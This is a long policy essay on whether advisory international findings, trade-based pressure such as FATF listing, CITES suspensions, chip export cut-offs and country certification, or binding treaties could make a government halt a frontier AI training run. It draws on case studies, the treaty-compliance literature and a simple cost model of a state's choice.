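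Britain separated the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and removed the inhabitants to make room for an American base on Diego Garcia. In February 2019 the ICJ advised that the separation had been unlawful and that Britain had to end its administration "as rapidly as possible". The General Assembly gave Britain six months to do so. Britain let the deadline pass and said the opinion was not binding.

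In 2021 a chamber of ITLOS relied on the opinion in a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives, treating Mauritius's sovereignty over the Chagos Islands as settled. Britain opened negotiations with Mauritius in November 2022, announced a deal in October 2024 (Africanews, 2024) and signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. The treaty would give Mauritius sovereignty but let Britain and the United States keep the base, for which Britain would pay roughly $130 million a year. British ministers defended the treaty as a way to protect the base before a court issued a binding ruling against them, so the opinion seems to have worked partly by making a binding ruling more likely.

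The United States then reversed its position. In January 2026 the British government delayed a House of Lords debate after Conservatives argued that ratification would breach a 1966 agreement with Washington. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) rejects that argument. By February Britain was promising not to proceed without American support, according to Reuters' *Britain has not paused Chagos Island deal ratification after US criticism* (2026). Britain cannot ratify the treaty until Parliament passes a law, and the bill ran out of time in the Lords, as The Spectator's *This isn’t the end of the Chagos debacle* (2026) explains.

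In April a British minister, Stephen Doughty, confirmed that the government had shelved ratification indefinitely because of American opposition, according to Stratfor's *Minister Confirms Treaty Ratification for Chagos Islands Handover Shelved* (2026). Xinhua's *UK forced to drop legislation to return Chagos Islands to Mauritius* (2026) reports officials as saying they were not abandoning the deal entirely. In June the treaty was still stalled and Mauritius was threatening legal action, according to *US pressure halts UK transfer of Chagos to Mauritius* (2026). More than seven years after the opinion, Britain had promised to do most of what the ICJ advised but had not yet done it.

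On 23 July 2025 the ICJ advised unanimously that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state in breach may have to stop the harmful conduct and pay compensation. It is hard to tell whether states are following the opinion, because it names no state and sets no deadline. The United States left the Paris climate agreement six months later, but it had given notice before the court ruled. The opinion will probably matter most in national courts, where campaigners can use it to argue that a government's existing duties are stricter than ministers admit.

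### The UN's human rights committees

Eight UN committees of independent experts hear complaints from individuals against states that have accepted the procedure. A committee decides whether the state violated a human rights treaty and may recommend that the state release a prisoner, pay compensation or change a law. These decisions, called "views", are not formally binding, as Media Defence's *Recourse Under Treaty Bodies* explains.

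Ullmann and von Staden (2024), in *A Room Full of 'Views'*, assembled every published UN treaty body decision from 1979 to 2019 and matched each with information on what the state did next. States comply with 19 to 39 per cent of these decisions, depending partly on whether partial compliance counts, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*. The same article puts compliance with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights at 50 to 60 per cent, and with those of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights at 14 per cent. Both courts issue binding judgments, so the treaty bodies achieve higher compliance than one binding court, the Inter-American Court. But the courts deal with different countries and order different remedies, and a judgment that requires a state to do ten things is harder to carry out in full than one that requires a payment.

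Many governments answer the committees late or stall, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Improving domestic compliance with UN treaty body decisions*. Schoner, a political scientist at Princeton, finds that governments improve their respect for rights against the most severe physical abuses immediately after a committee finds a violation, but the improvement is short-lived and comes mainly from cases in which civil society groups represented the victim. A recommendation that State A halt its training run might similarly have its greatest effect in the first few weeks, if an organisation there were ready to press for it.

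In 1994 the Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's criminal ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy, and it recommended repeal. Tasmania refused. Australia's federal government had already told the committee that it disagreed with Tasmania, so the finding gave it an international reason to do what it already wanted to do. Within nine months the federal parliament went further than the committee had asked and passed a law protecting the private sexual conduct of consenting adults everywhere in Australia. Tasmania repealed its ban in 1997.

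Committees can also ask a state to hold off on an action while they consider a case, which is closer to an order to halt. In June 1999 the Human Rights Committee asked the Philippines not to execute three men while it examined their complaint, but the Philippines executed them two weeks later.

### Which cases resemble a halt

The table compares the advice in these cases with a recommendation to stop State A's run.

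| Advice | Cost of following it | Can others see a departure? | Support at home | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep borders open in an epidemic | Blame if the disease arrives | Yes, at once | Usually weak | None |
| Cut catches | Lost income for fishing fleets | Limits yes, real catches less easily | Strong among campaigners, weak in ports | About six months |
| Remove the wall | Loss of what Israel saw as protection | Yes | Very weak | None |
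| Leave Chagos | Annual payments and a quarrel with an ally | Yes | Divided | "As rapidly as possible" |
| Protect the climate | Changes across the whole economy | Yes, but slowly | Divided | No deadline |
| Carry out a committee's views | Often small | Yes, but few people look | Varies | Usually about six months to reply |
| Halt State A's run | Idle chips and perhaps a lost lead | Only with inspections | Unknown | Days |

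Of these cases, mackerel fishing is the most similar to AI training in what a government loses by following the advice. Another country may catch the fish that one fleet leaves in the sea, and a developer that stops training may lose its lead to one that continues. In both cases, a government that is alone in following the advice bears the whole loss and gets only part of the benefit. The mackerel countries responded by making part of the recommended cut, and State A might do something similar by recommending a shorter pause or asking its developer for more tests. But a partial cut in fishing still leaves more fish alive, whereas a training run that pauses from day 30 to day 45 and then continues produces the same model two weeks late.

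The Wall and Chagos opinions are closer comparisons on security. Israel thought the barrier was saving lives, and Britain would not risk the base or its alliance with the United States. If State A's government comes to see the model as a military asset, advice alone will probably not stop the training run, and a change of policy several years later would come too late. Chagos also shows that a government willing to comply may need a stronger ally's consent, which could matter if State A's developer trains on chips from abroad.

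The committees' record probably makes a halt look easier to secure than it would be. States ignore most of the committees' views, even though releasing a prisoner or paying compensation seldom threatens a government's main interests. They can often do so quietly, as State A could if nobody outside the country knew whether the chips were running. Airlines and travellers, by contrast, notice a closed border within hours.

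Epidemics are the best guide to how quickly states respond. Roughly a third of all states first restricted their borders in the eight days after the WHO's declaration on COVID-19, and many accepted heavy losses in trade and tourism. They believed the WHO's warning but ignored its advice on how to respond. So if an international finding frightens governments, they can act on it before day 40, even at great expense and without a legal duty. A trigger finding that a model can help people design pathogens might similarly persuade State A to do more than the treaty body recommended, for example by stopping every large training run in the country or taking custody of the saved model.

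The finding might also provoke other countries. On day 30, every rival would learn from it that the capability is within reach and that State A's developer already has it. State B could respond by halting its own runs, but it could also speed them up or try to steal the saved version. To reduce this risk, the treaty body could first confidentially inform the governments that host frontier developers, so that they could announce their halts together. This would use up some of the 90 days left in the run, and it would work only if none of those governments used the warning to get ahead.

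## Ways to attach consequences to advisory findings

A government that may lawfully ignore a recommendation can still suffer economically if banks, customs officers or suppliers abroad react. A treaty can arrange such reactions in advance. For example, it could leave State A free to continue its training run after day 30 but commit every other party to stop supplying State A with chips if it does.

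### Money-laundering lists

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It publishes 40 recommendations on how countries should prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, none of them legally binding. About once a decade, experts from other countries and organisations study a country's laws, visit it and write an evaluation. FATF's members discuss the evaluation and can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public list.

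Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their weaknesses under closer monitoring (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). The "black list" is for worse offenders. In the most serious cases, Iran and North Korea, FATF has asked governments to make their banks restrict or end dealings with those countries.

Grey-listing does not prohibit any payment, but foreign banks may ask more questions about payments to a listed country or stop serving its banks, because their own regulators can fine them for handling dirty money. To get off the list, the country has to complete an agreed plan. South Africa, Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso came off the list in October 2025 (FATF 2025), and Algeria and Namibia followed in June 2026 (FATF 2026).

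*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites FATF figures showing that the share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but cautions that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

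Researchers disagree about the banks' role in this. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, point out that Morse's result on bank liabilities used only ten countries, and report that it disappears in the full sample. In later work they found no significant link between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They suggest that banks rely more on companies that sell detailed risk profiles of individual clients. On their account, governments change their laws because they believe listing will hurt them, even though it mostly does not.

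*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) argues that earlier studies missed the effect of grey-listing because annual data cannot show what happens around the date of listing. The study used more frequent data and compared each country's flows with what its economy and world markets would predict. Grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after delisting. The better timing makes a moderate effect more likely than none, but the effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

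Cloud companies, insurers and lenders could fill the banks' role for AI. They would need their own reason to avoid State A, such as the risk of a fine at home. Listing would also have to happen much faster. FATF normally decides on listings three times a year, and an AI list on that schedule might not include State A until its training run was over.

### Food standards in trade law

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency, publishes voluntary food standards, such as how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. Since 1995 the WTO's agreement on food safety has given these standards legal effect. If a country's import rule conforms to a Codex standard, WTO judges must presume that the rule is lawful. A country may be stricter, but it needs a scientific justification, which it may have to defend if an exporter complains.

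Departing from a standard is not automatically unlawful. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges rejected a reading of the agreement that would have required governments to conform, because it would have made voluntary standards binding. They still ruled against Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef because the risk assessment behind it was inadequate. Europe kept the ban and accepted retaliation. In a smaller case, Europe had reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. Peru challenged this, relying on a Codex standard that allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier. Peru won in 2002, and Europe changed its labelling rules the next year.

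An AI agreement could copy the presumption with a clause like this:

> A restriction on supplying chips or computing services to a Party shall be presumed consistent with the trade agreements between the Parties if that Party has let a training run continue after a trigger finding.

This would protect State B from a trade complaint if it cut off State A, but it would not oblige State B to do anything. It would also give governments a reason to fight over the findings. Codex adopted its standard on growth hormones in 1995 by only 33 votes to 29, because members knew by then that the standard would matter in a trade dispute. A treaty body whose findings could cut off a country's chip supply should expect similar lobbying.

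### Suspending wildlife trade

CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, allows its conference to make recommendations to a country that is not complying. The parties built a system of sanctions on this power. Their Standing Committee recommends that all members suspend trade with the country, either in one species or in everything the convention covers. According to *Enforcing CITES* (Sand, 2013), the treaty's original text did not provide for such embargoes, but the parties had used them against at least 43 states since 1985.

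Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, points out that nothing in the convention obliges other countries to apply a suspension. Importing countries still pass the recommendations on to the people who need them. Japan's trade ministry, METI, for example, publishes a list in Japanese with the date each suspension took effect. Switzerland, which keeps the treaty's records, often questioned the legal basis for these sanctions. Some countries have threatened to challenge them at the WTO, but none had done so by early 2024.

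Suspensions seem to work best when the country can comply easily. In January 2016 the CITES committee agreed to suspend trade with 14 countries over missing annual reports, according to tralac's *CITES meeting takes bold decisions in fight against illicit wildlife trafficking*. A later CITES report lists five countries still suspended for this reason, and only two of them, Grenada and São Tomé and Príncipe, were among the 14. Brunei ended its suspension in February 2024 by submitting its missing reports. Afghanistan had been suspended since 2013.

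The record is worse when a country has to pass laws or police a trade. In 2023 Voigt and Scanlon counted 31 suspensions in force, all against developing states, while close to half of the parties still lacked laws that fully met the convention's requirements. They still think the threat of sanctions made countries comply much faster. Djibouti has been suspended since 2004 over its legislation, according to METI's list. *Holding governments accountable for their commitments*, a study of how CITES reviewed the seahorse trade, found that many of the 78 countries involved did not engage with the review or gave very little information.

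Cambodia exports long-tailed macaques for medical research, and CITES has long worried that traders pass off wild monkeys as captive-bred. In November 2025 the CITES secretariat made a series of recommendations to Cambodia. *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade* (Flynn, 2026) reports that almost a year later the secretariat found only limited improvements and still could not rule out fraud. Stopping a frontier training run would be more like reforming that industry than like filing a late report, because State A would have to confront a company that earns a lot of money.

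### Closing the market to outsiders

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to limit trade with countries outside the treaty. Parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from these countries starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the limits if the parties determined that it was following the protocol's rules anyway.

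The pressure on outsiders grew as more countries joined, because each new member closed another market to them. South Korea, which made CFCs and exported products containing them, joined in 1992, probably with these limits in mind. But the parties had also created a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India had insisted on financial help before joining. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the threat from that of the money.

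An AI agreement could use the same kind of duty against a member that ignores advice:

> If a Party lets a training run continue for more than three days after a trigger finding, every other Party shall stop exporting AI chips to it and cut off computing power rented by persons in its territory. The other Parties shall resume supplies once the Party halts the run.

The finding would still be only advisory for State A, but it would bind everyone who supplies State A. This might make the agreement easier for State A's parliament to approve, though its government would surely notice that it was still under pressure to stop.

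### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need adequate AI rules and the ability to enforce them. The rules might require licences for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies themselves, so countries with frontier developers would not have to show foreign inspectors their technical secrets. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to do the monitoring for them.

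Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would not export chips or other AI inputs to them. The import ban would be very hard to enforce because a customs officer cannot see which model helped to design a car or write its software. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need to develop further. Chip exports would be much easier to control because governments can count chips.

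The best idea in Trager and colleagues' proposal is that countries should have to write the trade limits into their own laws before they can be certified. Punishing a country usually takes a political decision, and each government would like another to bear the burden. With the limits already in law, punishment follows automatically, and a government that doesn't want to impose it has to change the law and risk its own certificate. The drawback is that if one key market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

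Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar their airlines if they do not. A single government can also act quickly, as Britain did when it stopped flights to Sharm el-Sheikh four days after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed in October 2015. With a similar delay, the first restrictions on State A would come on day 34.

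Certification is designed as a review of a country's whole regulatory system and could take months. To be useful against a single training run, certification would need a rule that suspends a country's certificate within days if it ignores a trigger finding.

### Chip controls since 2023

American policy came close to this idea and then moved away from it. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely and most other countries faced limits, though data centre operators could qualify for more chips by meeting security standards. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

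Since then the controls have become part of trade bargaining. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and in July it said it would grant licences. In December it agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that sells exceptions will find it harder to convince State A that ignoring a finding would cut off its chip supply.

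### What State A would lose

Suppose State A ignores a finding on day 30, and the supply clause's export ban takes effect on day 33. If the developer trains on chips it already has at home, the ban does not affect the current run, which finishes on day 120 as planned. It affects only the next run, for which the developer may need newer chips. A developer that expected a ban could also have stockpiled chips.

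Rented computing is different. If the developer trains on 100,000 chips in State B, the owner can cut it off on day 33, with 87 days of work left. Suppose the developer moves the saved model to 40,000 similar chips at home. If speed depends only on the number of chips, the remaining work takes

87 × (100,000 ÷ 40,000) ≈ 218 days

and the run ends around day 251. The cut-off delays the model by more than four months without any order to State A, which would leave time for negotiation or a binding decision.

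At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, State B's data centre loses $7.2 million a day until it finds another customer. Its government will therefore be tempted to look for a reason to keep the contract, and the threat to State B's own certificate is meant to deter it.

### When State A is the United States or China

These mechanisms have worked mainly on countries that need something from richer ones. Grey-listing hurts emerging economies most, and all the CITES suspensions in force in 2023 applied to developing states. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to host a frontier training run, are harder to pressure this way. American companies design most of the leading AI chips and own the largest cloud businesses, so in many cases the United States would be asked to withhold its own products from itself. China makes its own AI chips, though weaker ones, and American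 controls have already denied it many of the best, so Washington cannot threaten to cut those off. Renewed chip sales would restore some of that leverage, but they would also help Chinese developers train models.

The main reply is that neither the United States nor China can build frontier AI alone. American companies still rely heavily on chips made in Taiwan, which need memory largely from South Korea and machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, but its chipmakers need foreign machines and American design software. A large enough group of suppliers and customers can get even the United States to change policy, as Europe's threat to retaliate over steel tariffs did in 2003. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, so they would be very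 reluctant to cut off American developers.

The best evidence for mutual dependence comes from the trade conflict of 2025. On 4 April, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths and magnets. In a truce announced in Geneva on 12 May, it promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The United States understood this to include the export controls. But magnets stayed scarce, and a shortage closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week that month. The United States also restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May. On 10 June the two sides agreed in outline on how to carry out the truce, and the software restrictions ended in early July. In October China announced much wider controls and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Within weeks, both governments had suspended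 their newest measures for a year.

So each country can hurt the other badly enough to make it resume negotiations. But they mostly traded relief from each other's restrictions, and neither gave up developing a technology it considered vital. The pressure also worked slowly relative to the length of a training run. The Geneva truce came 38 days after China's April controls, and the June agreement came 67 days after them. If similar pressure on State A began on day 33 and took as long, State A would promise on day 71 to halt but might not settle how to do it until day 100, with 20 days of training left.

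The dependence may not last either. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in an American rare-earth producer, and that year Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips. If both countries succeed in reducing their dependence, a supply clause agreed today would gradually become less effective against the United States and China, the countries it is most important to restrain.

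## Whether legal form itself changes what states do

Cutting off supplies would put limited pressure on the United States or China, so it matters a lot whether a legal duty by itself changes what a government does. Governments obey many of the rulings that bind them, but that does not show the duty changed their conduct, because they choose which treaties to join and tend to choose rules they expect to follow anyway.

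Suppose 20 states could join an AI agreement. After a trigger finding, 12 would halt training even without a treaty, and the other eight would not. If only the 12 join, compliance is 100 per cent but the treaty has changed nothing. Now suppose a different treaty also attracts four of the other eight, and one of those four halts because the treaty binds it. Compliance falls to 13 out of 16, or 81 per cent, but this treaty has stopped training in one state that would otherwise have continued.

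Researchers call this problem a selection effect: the states inside a treaty already differed from the states outside it before they joined.

### Easy music

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made the classic case for expecting states to keep their treaties. They concede that nobody can measure how often states comply in general, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and give reasons for it. Officials have no time to reassess the pros and cons of every commitment, so they follow the existing rule unless something has clearly changed. Ministries follow routines, and anyone who proposes an outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". Negotiation also brings a treaty closer to the interests of the states that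 sign it. Chayes and Chayes think that when states fall short, they often have not decided to cheat.

These reasons are weaker for State A on day 31. A decision to stop the country's leading AI developer would reach the head of government within hours, who would certainly recalculate. Routine could still help if a standing law had already made the halt the default, because ministers who wanted the training run to continue would have to argue for breaking the law.

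Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may comply with treaties because they sign easy ones when they cannot enforce difficult ones. They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed school orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier music.

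Downs and his co-authors measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many famous agreements are shallow. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and his co-authors also argue that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts in CFCs that producers were already willing to make. That is more plausible for the halving agreed in 1987 than for the complete phase-out that followed.

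In their model, deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them, but each can gain by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A 5 per cent cut holds if each country would respond to cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Even a threat to suspend it forever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. Halting a frontier training run is a very deep commitment, so by this reasoning it needs unusually strong enforcement.

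Oil tankers are a good test because governments tried two kinds of rule. From 1954 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at roughly three to 30 times the limit. In 1978 they switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can check in port. The tanks were expensive, yet compliance became almost perfect. Writers who follow Chayes and Chayes credit the easier inspections. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The new rule probably needed both easy inspection and the threat of detention. An AI agreement could copy it by requiring metering equipment in data centres and having suppliers refuse to serve any centre without it.

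The first START treaty, signed in 1991, is a difficult case for the sceptics because it cut American and Soviet nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent without any enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. They also accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but they object that governments don't know how to produce such changes on purpose.

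### The dispute over IMF commitments

A better test compares states that took on a legal duty with similar states that did not. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty allows this comparison because a country could belong to the IMF for decades before accepting it. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were less likely to restrict current account payments. She attributed this to reputation, since a government that breaks a legal promise looks unreliable to investors. Governments were also more likely to comply when others in their region did.

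von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that governments accept Article VIII when they are already prepared to keep their payments open. Some of the reasons, such as a finance minister's commitment to open markets, appear in no dataset. She built a statistical model to allow for these hidden differences, and concluded that the legal commitment had little effect beyond the conditions that led governments to make it.

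In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) pointed out that a treaty can attract the governments most willing to comply and still hold them to their promise later, when they are less willing. They also criticised von Stein's model for depending on strong assumptions about the shape of the data. They instead matched countries that had accepted the article with countries that looked similar but had not, and the effect remained. But matching cannot directly account for unrecorded differences between countries, which were von Stein's concern.

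Researchers have since reanalysed the same data several times, partly to test whether states still keep the promise after a different party takes power. Legal obligation probably has some effect, but its estimated size depends heavily on the method. The result may not apply to AI, because blocking payments alarms investors within days, whereas letting a training run continue might please them.

### What 224 studies found

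In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian health lawyer, published a review of treaties of every kind. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects in numbers, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the researchers converted each estimate into a z-statistic, which expresses a result relative to its statistical uncertainty, and then pooled the estimates by field.

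In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance showed measurable progress towards their goals. They found no such effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

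For treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that enforcement meant the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. The team had planned the comparison in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, rather than picking out a striking result afterwards.

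The timing of the effects is the most direct evidence on whether legal form matters. Studies that measured from signature found the largest effects, studies of ratification found much smaller ones, and studies of entry into force found none. If legal force caused most of the effect, the order should be reversed, since a state usually has no duty to perform a treaty it has only signed. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that governments change their views while negotiating. Alternatively, governments that intend to comply may change their policies early, so a study that starts at ratification misses the change.

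The review is weaker evidence against an AI treaty than its main finding suggests. It left out agreements between only two countries, such as the American-Soviet arms treaties, and a halt agreed between the United States and China would also fall into this group. Pooling results can also hide a treaty that worked among several that did not. The finding on enforcement has a selection problem too, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

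Even the good result for trade should be read with some caution. When other researchers tested WTO membership against outcomes it had little reason to affect, about 34 per cent of the relationships were statistically significant, more than three times the rate expected by chance. Countries that join the WTO differ from the rest in so many ways that membership seems to predict many outcomes it is unlikely to have caused.

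### A small model of State A's choice

A simple model shows when a legal duty would change State A's decision. Let *B* be what State A gains by letting the run continue, *p* the chance that others detect this, *R* the cost of their reaction, and *L* the added cost of breaking a legal duty, such as lost trust in State A's other promises. State A halts if

*B* < *p*(*R* + *L*)

Suppose *B* is 10, *p* is 0.8 and *R* is 8, in arbitrary units. If the finding is only a recommendation, *L* is zero, and State A loses 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average by continuing. That is less than 10, so it continues the run. If the finding is binding, State A halts only if 0.8 × (8 + *L*) exceeds 10, so *L* must be more than 4.5. The table shows how this threshold changes.

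| Change | *B* | *p* | *R* | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.5 |
| The model is worth less to State A | 6 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 (a recommendation is enough) |
| The model is worth twice as much | 20 | 0.8 | 8 | 17 |
| Detection is certain | 10 | 1.0 | 8 | 2 |
| Detection is a coin toss | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| Others react more strongly | 10 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.5 |

Legal form changes State A's decision only if *B* lies between *pR* and *p*(*R* + *L*). State A halts on advice alone if *B* is below that range, and ignores even a binding order if *B* is above it. With *L* at 5, the range runs from 6.4 to 10.4. The selection effect also applies here, because if only states with a *B* below 6.4 join, all of them comply without the legal duty changing any of their decisions.

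Better inspections make both the other states' reaction and the legal consequences more likely if they raise the chance of detection before day 120. A strong reaction also helps, and Downs and colleagues add that it should outweigh the violator's gain, whether or not it matches the harm to everyone else. But governments that expect to break a rule one day have a reason to keep penalties low. Downs and colleagues think trade negotiators did this, setting penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to allow some when domestic pressure was intense.

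The four quantities are related, although the model treats them as separate. A binding duty can increase *R*, because it gives other states a lawful reason to retaliate. Some of the legal cost, *L*, may arise even if no other state detects the violation, for example if officials refuse to break their own country's law. If all of it arose that way, State A would halt once *L* exceeded 3.6 instead of 4.5.

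The most important link is between *B* and what rivals do, because State A fears falling behind State B. If *B* fell from 10 to 6 because State B had verifiably stopped, State A would stop even without a legal duty. A treaty might therefore work mainly by assuring each government that the other has halted. A non-binding arrangement could do the same if each side could check that the other was complying, though a government might hesitate to rely on a promise that its rival could lawfully drop at any time.

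### Kyoto and Paris

Even if a binding duty helps a little, it may not be worth what negotiators have to give up to get it. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that hard law makes promises more credible but takes longer to negotiate and restricts governments more. Soft law is quicker, and states can learn from it before they commit. Kal Raustiala added in 2005 that governments can adjust a treaty's legal form, depth and monitoring separately. Negotiators who insist on a binding text may get one that requires less or has weaker checks.

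The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding limits that together required them to cut greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012, but it set no limits for developing countries, including China. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining such an agreement, and the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it but was far above its limit, and gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, before anyone could hold it to account.

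Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that remained in the Kyoto Protocol had complied with it. Nine of them emitted more than their limits and made up the difference with credits for cuts elsewhere. Many former communist countries complied easily because their industries had collapsed in the 1990s. The world's emissions still kept rising.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 binds its parties to submit and update national climate plans, but each government sets its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. Nearly every country joined, including the United States, which has since left, returned and left again. Even the procedure has been hard to enforce. About 95 per cent of the parties missed the February 2025 deadline for new plans. Expected warming has fallen since 2015, but cheap solar panels and batteries explain part of that.

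Paris gained wider participation than Kyoto by accepting less legal force, but treaties don't always face this trade-off. Researchers who compared participation across many environmental treaties found that states did not seem to avoid those with monitoring and enforcement. Offers of assistance attracted members, and procedures for settling disputes tended to as well. The ozone treaty, which had a fund for poorer countries, fits the finding about assistance.

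A halt also needs fewer participants than a climate agreement, because few countries host frontier developers. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that a small group could agree faster than the whole world. Hoffman's team also found signs that treaties negotiated in smaller groups have larger effects. But a small group has less legitimacy with the countries it leaves out, which would share the harm from an accident. Baker suggests that the first members commit to a global regime and let others join on the same terms, perhaps with access to advanced models in return. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1990, when they signed a chemical weapons accord and promised to work for a worldwide ban, which followed in 1993.

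### Three positions on AI

MIRI wants states to agree on enforceable limits before anyone builds superintelligence. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited uses and behaviours, with robust enforcement. With less than a month left, they have not done so. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, see AI companies' own warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work.

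The best argument for a binding limit is that some mistakes with AI may be impossible to correct, whereas states could tighten the ozone treaty over many years. A voluntary standard also gives governments little assurance that their rivals will stop training. On this view, a binding limit is worth having even if it takes years to agree on, because governments that start with soft rules may never adopt binding ones.

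Speed is the main difficulty. Baker points out that states took more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to the statute of the IAEA. Some campaigners therefore ask governments to act at home now. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, calls on every country to license AI systems before developers build and release them, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself. He also wants countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, which would raise *R* even before a treaty is agreed.

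The heads of the AI companies who briefed the Security Council in September favour starting with standards and shared testing. Supporters of this approach can argue that if American and Chinese laboratories cannot agree on how to test whether an AI model can design a pathogen, a binding clause will produce a legal dispute on day 30 and no halt. Common tests would make findings harder to reject and violations easier to detect. In the model, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the legal cost needed from 12 to 4.5, which may be easier than increasing *L* by the same amount. Voluntary standards can also acquire legal force later, as food standards did in trade law.

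But tests don't make winning the race less valuable. A government might accept every result and still let its developer continue. Hoffman's team found no benefit from transparency provisions alone. The companies also have an interest in a stage of cooperation that requires nobody to stop. Standards are therefore better as a first step than as a substitute for a duty to halt, and drafters could agree in advance that the duty takes effect once the parties have adopted a common test.

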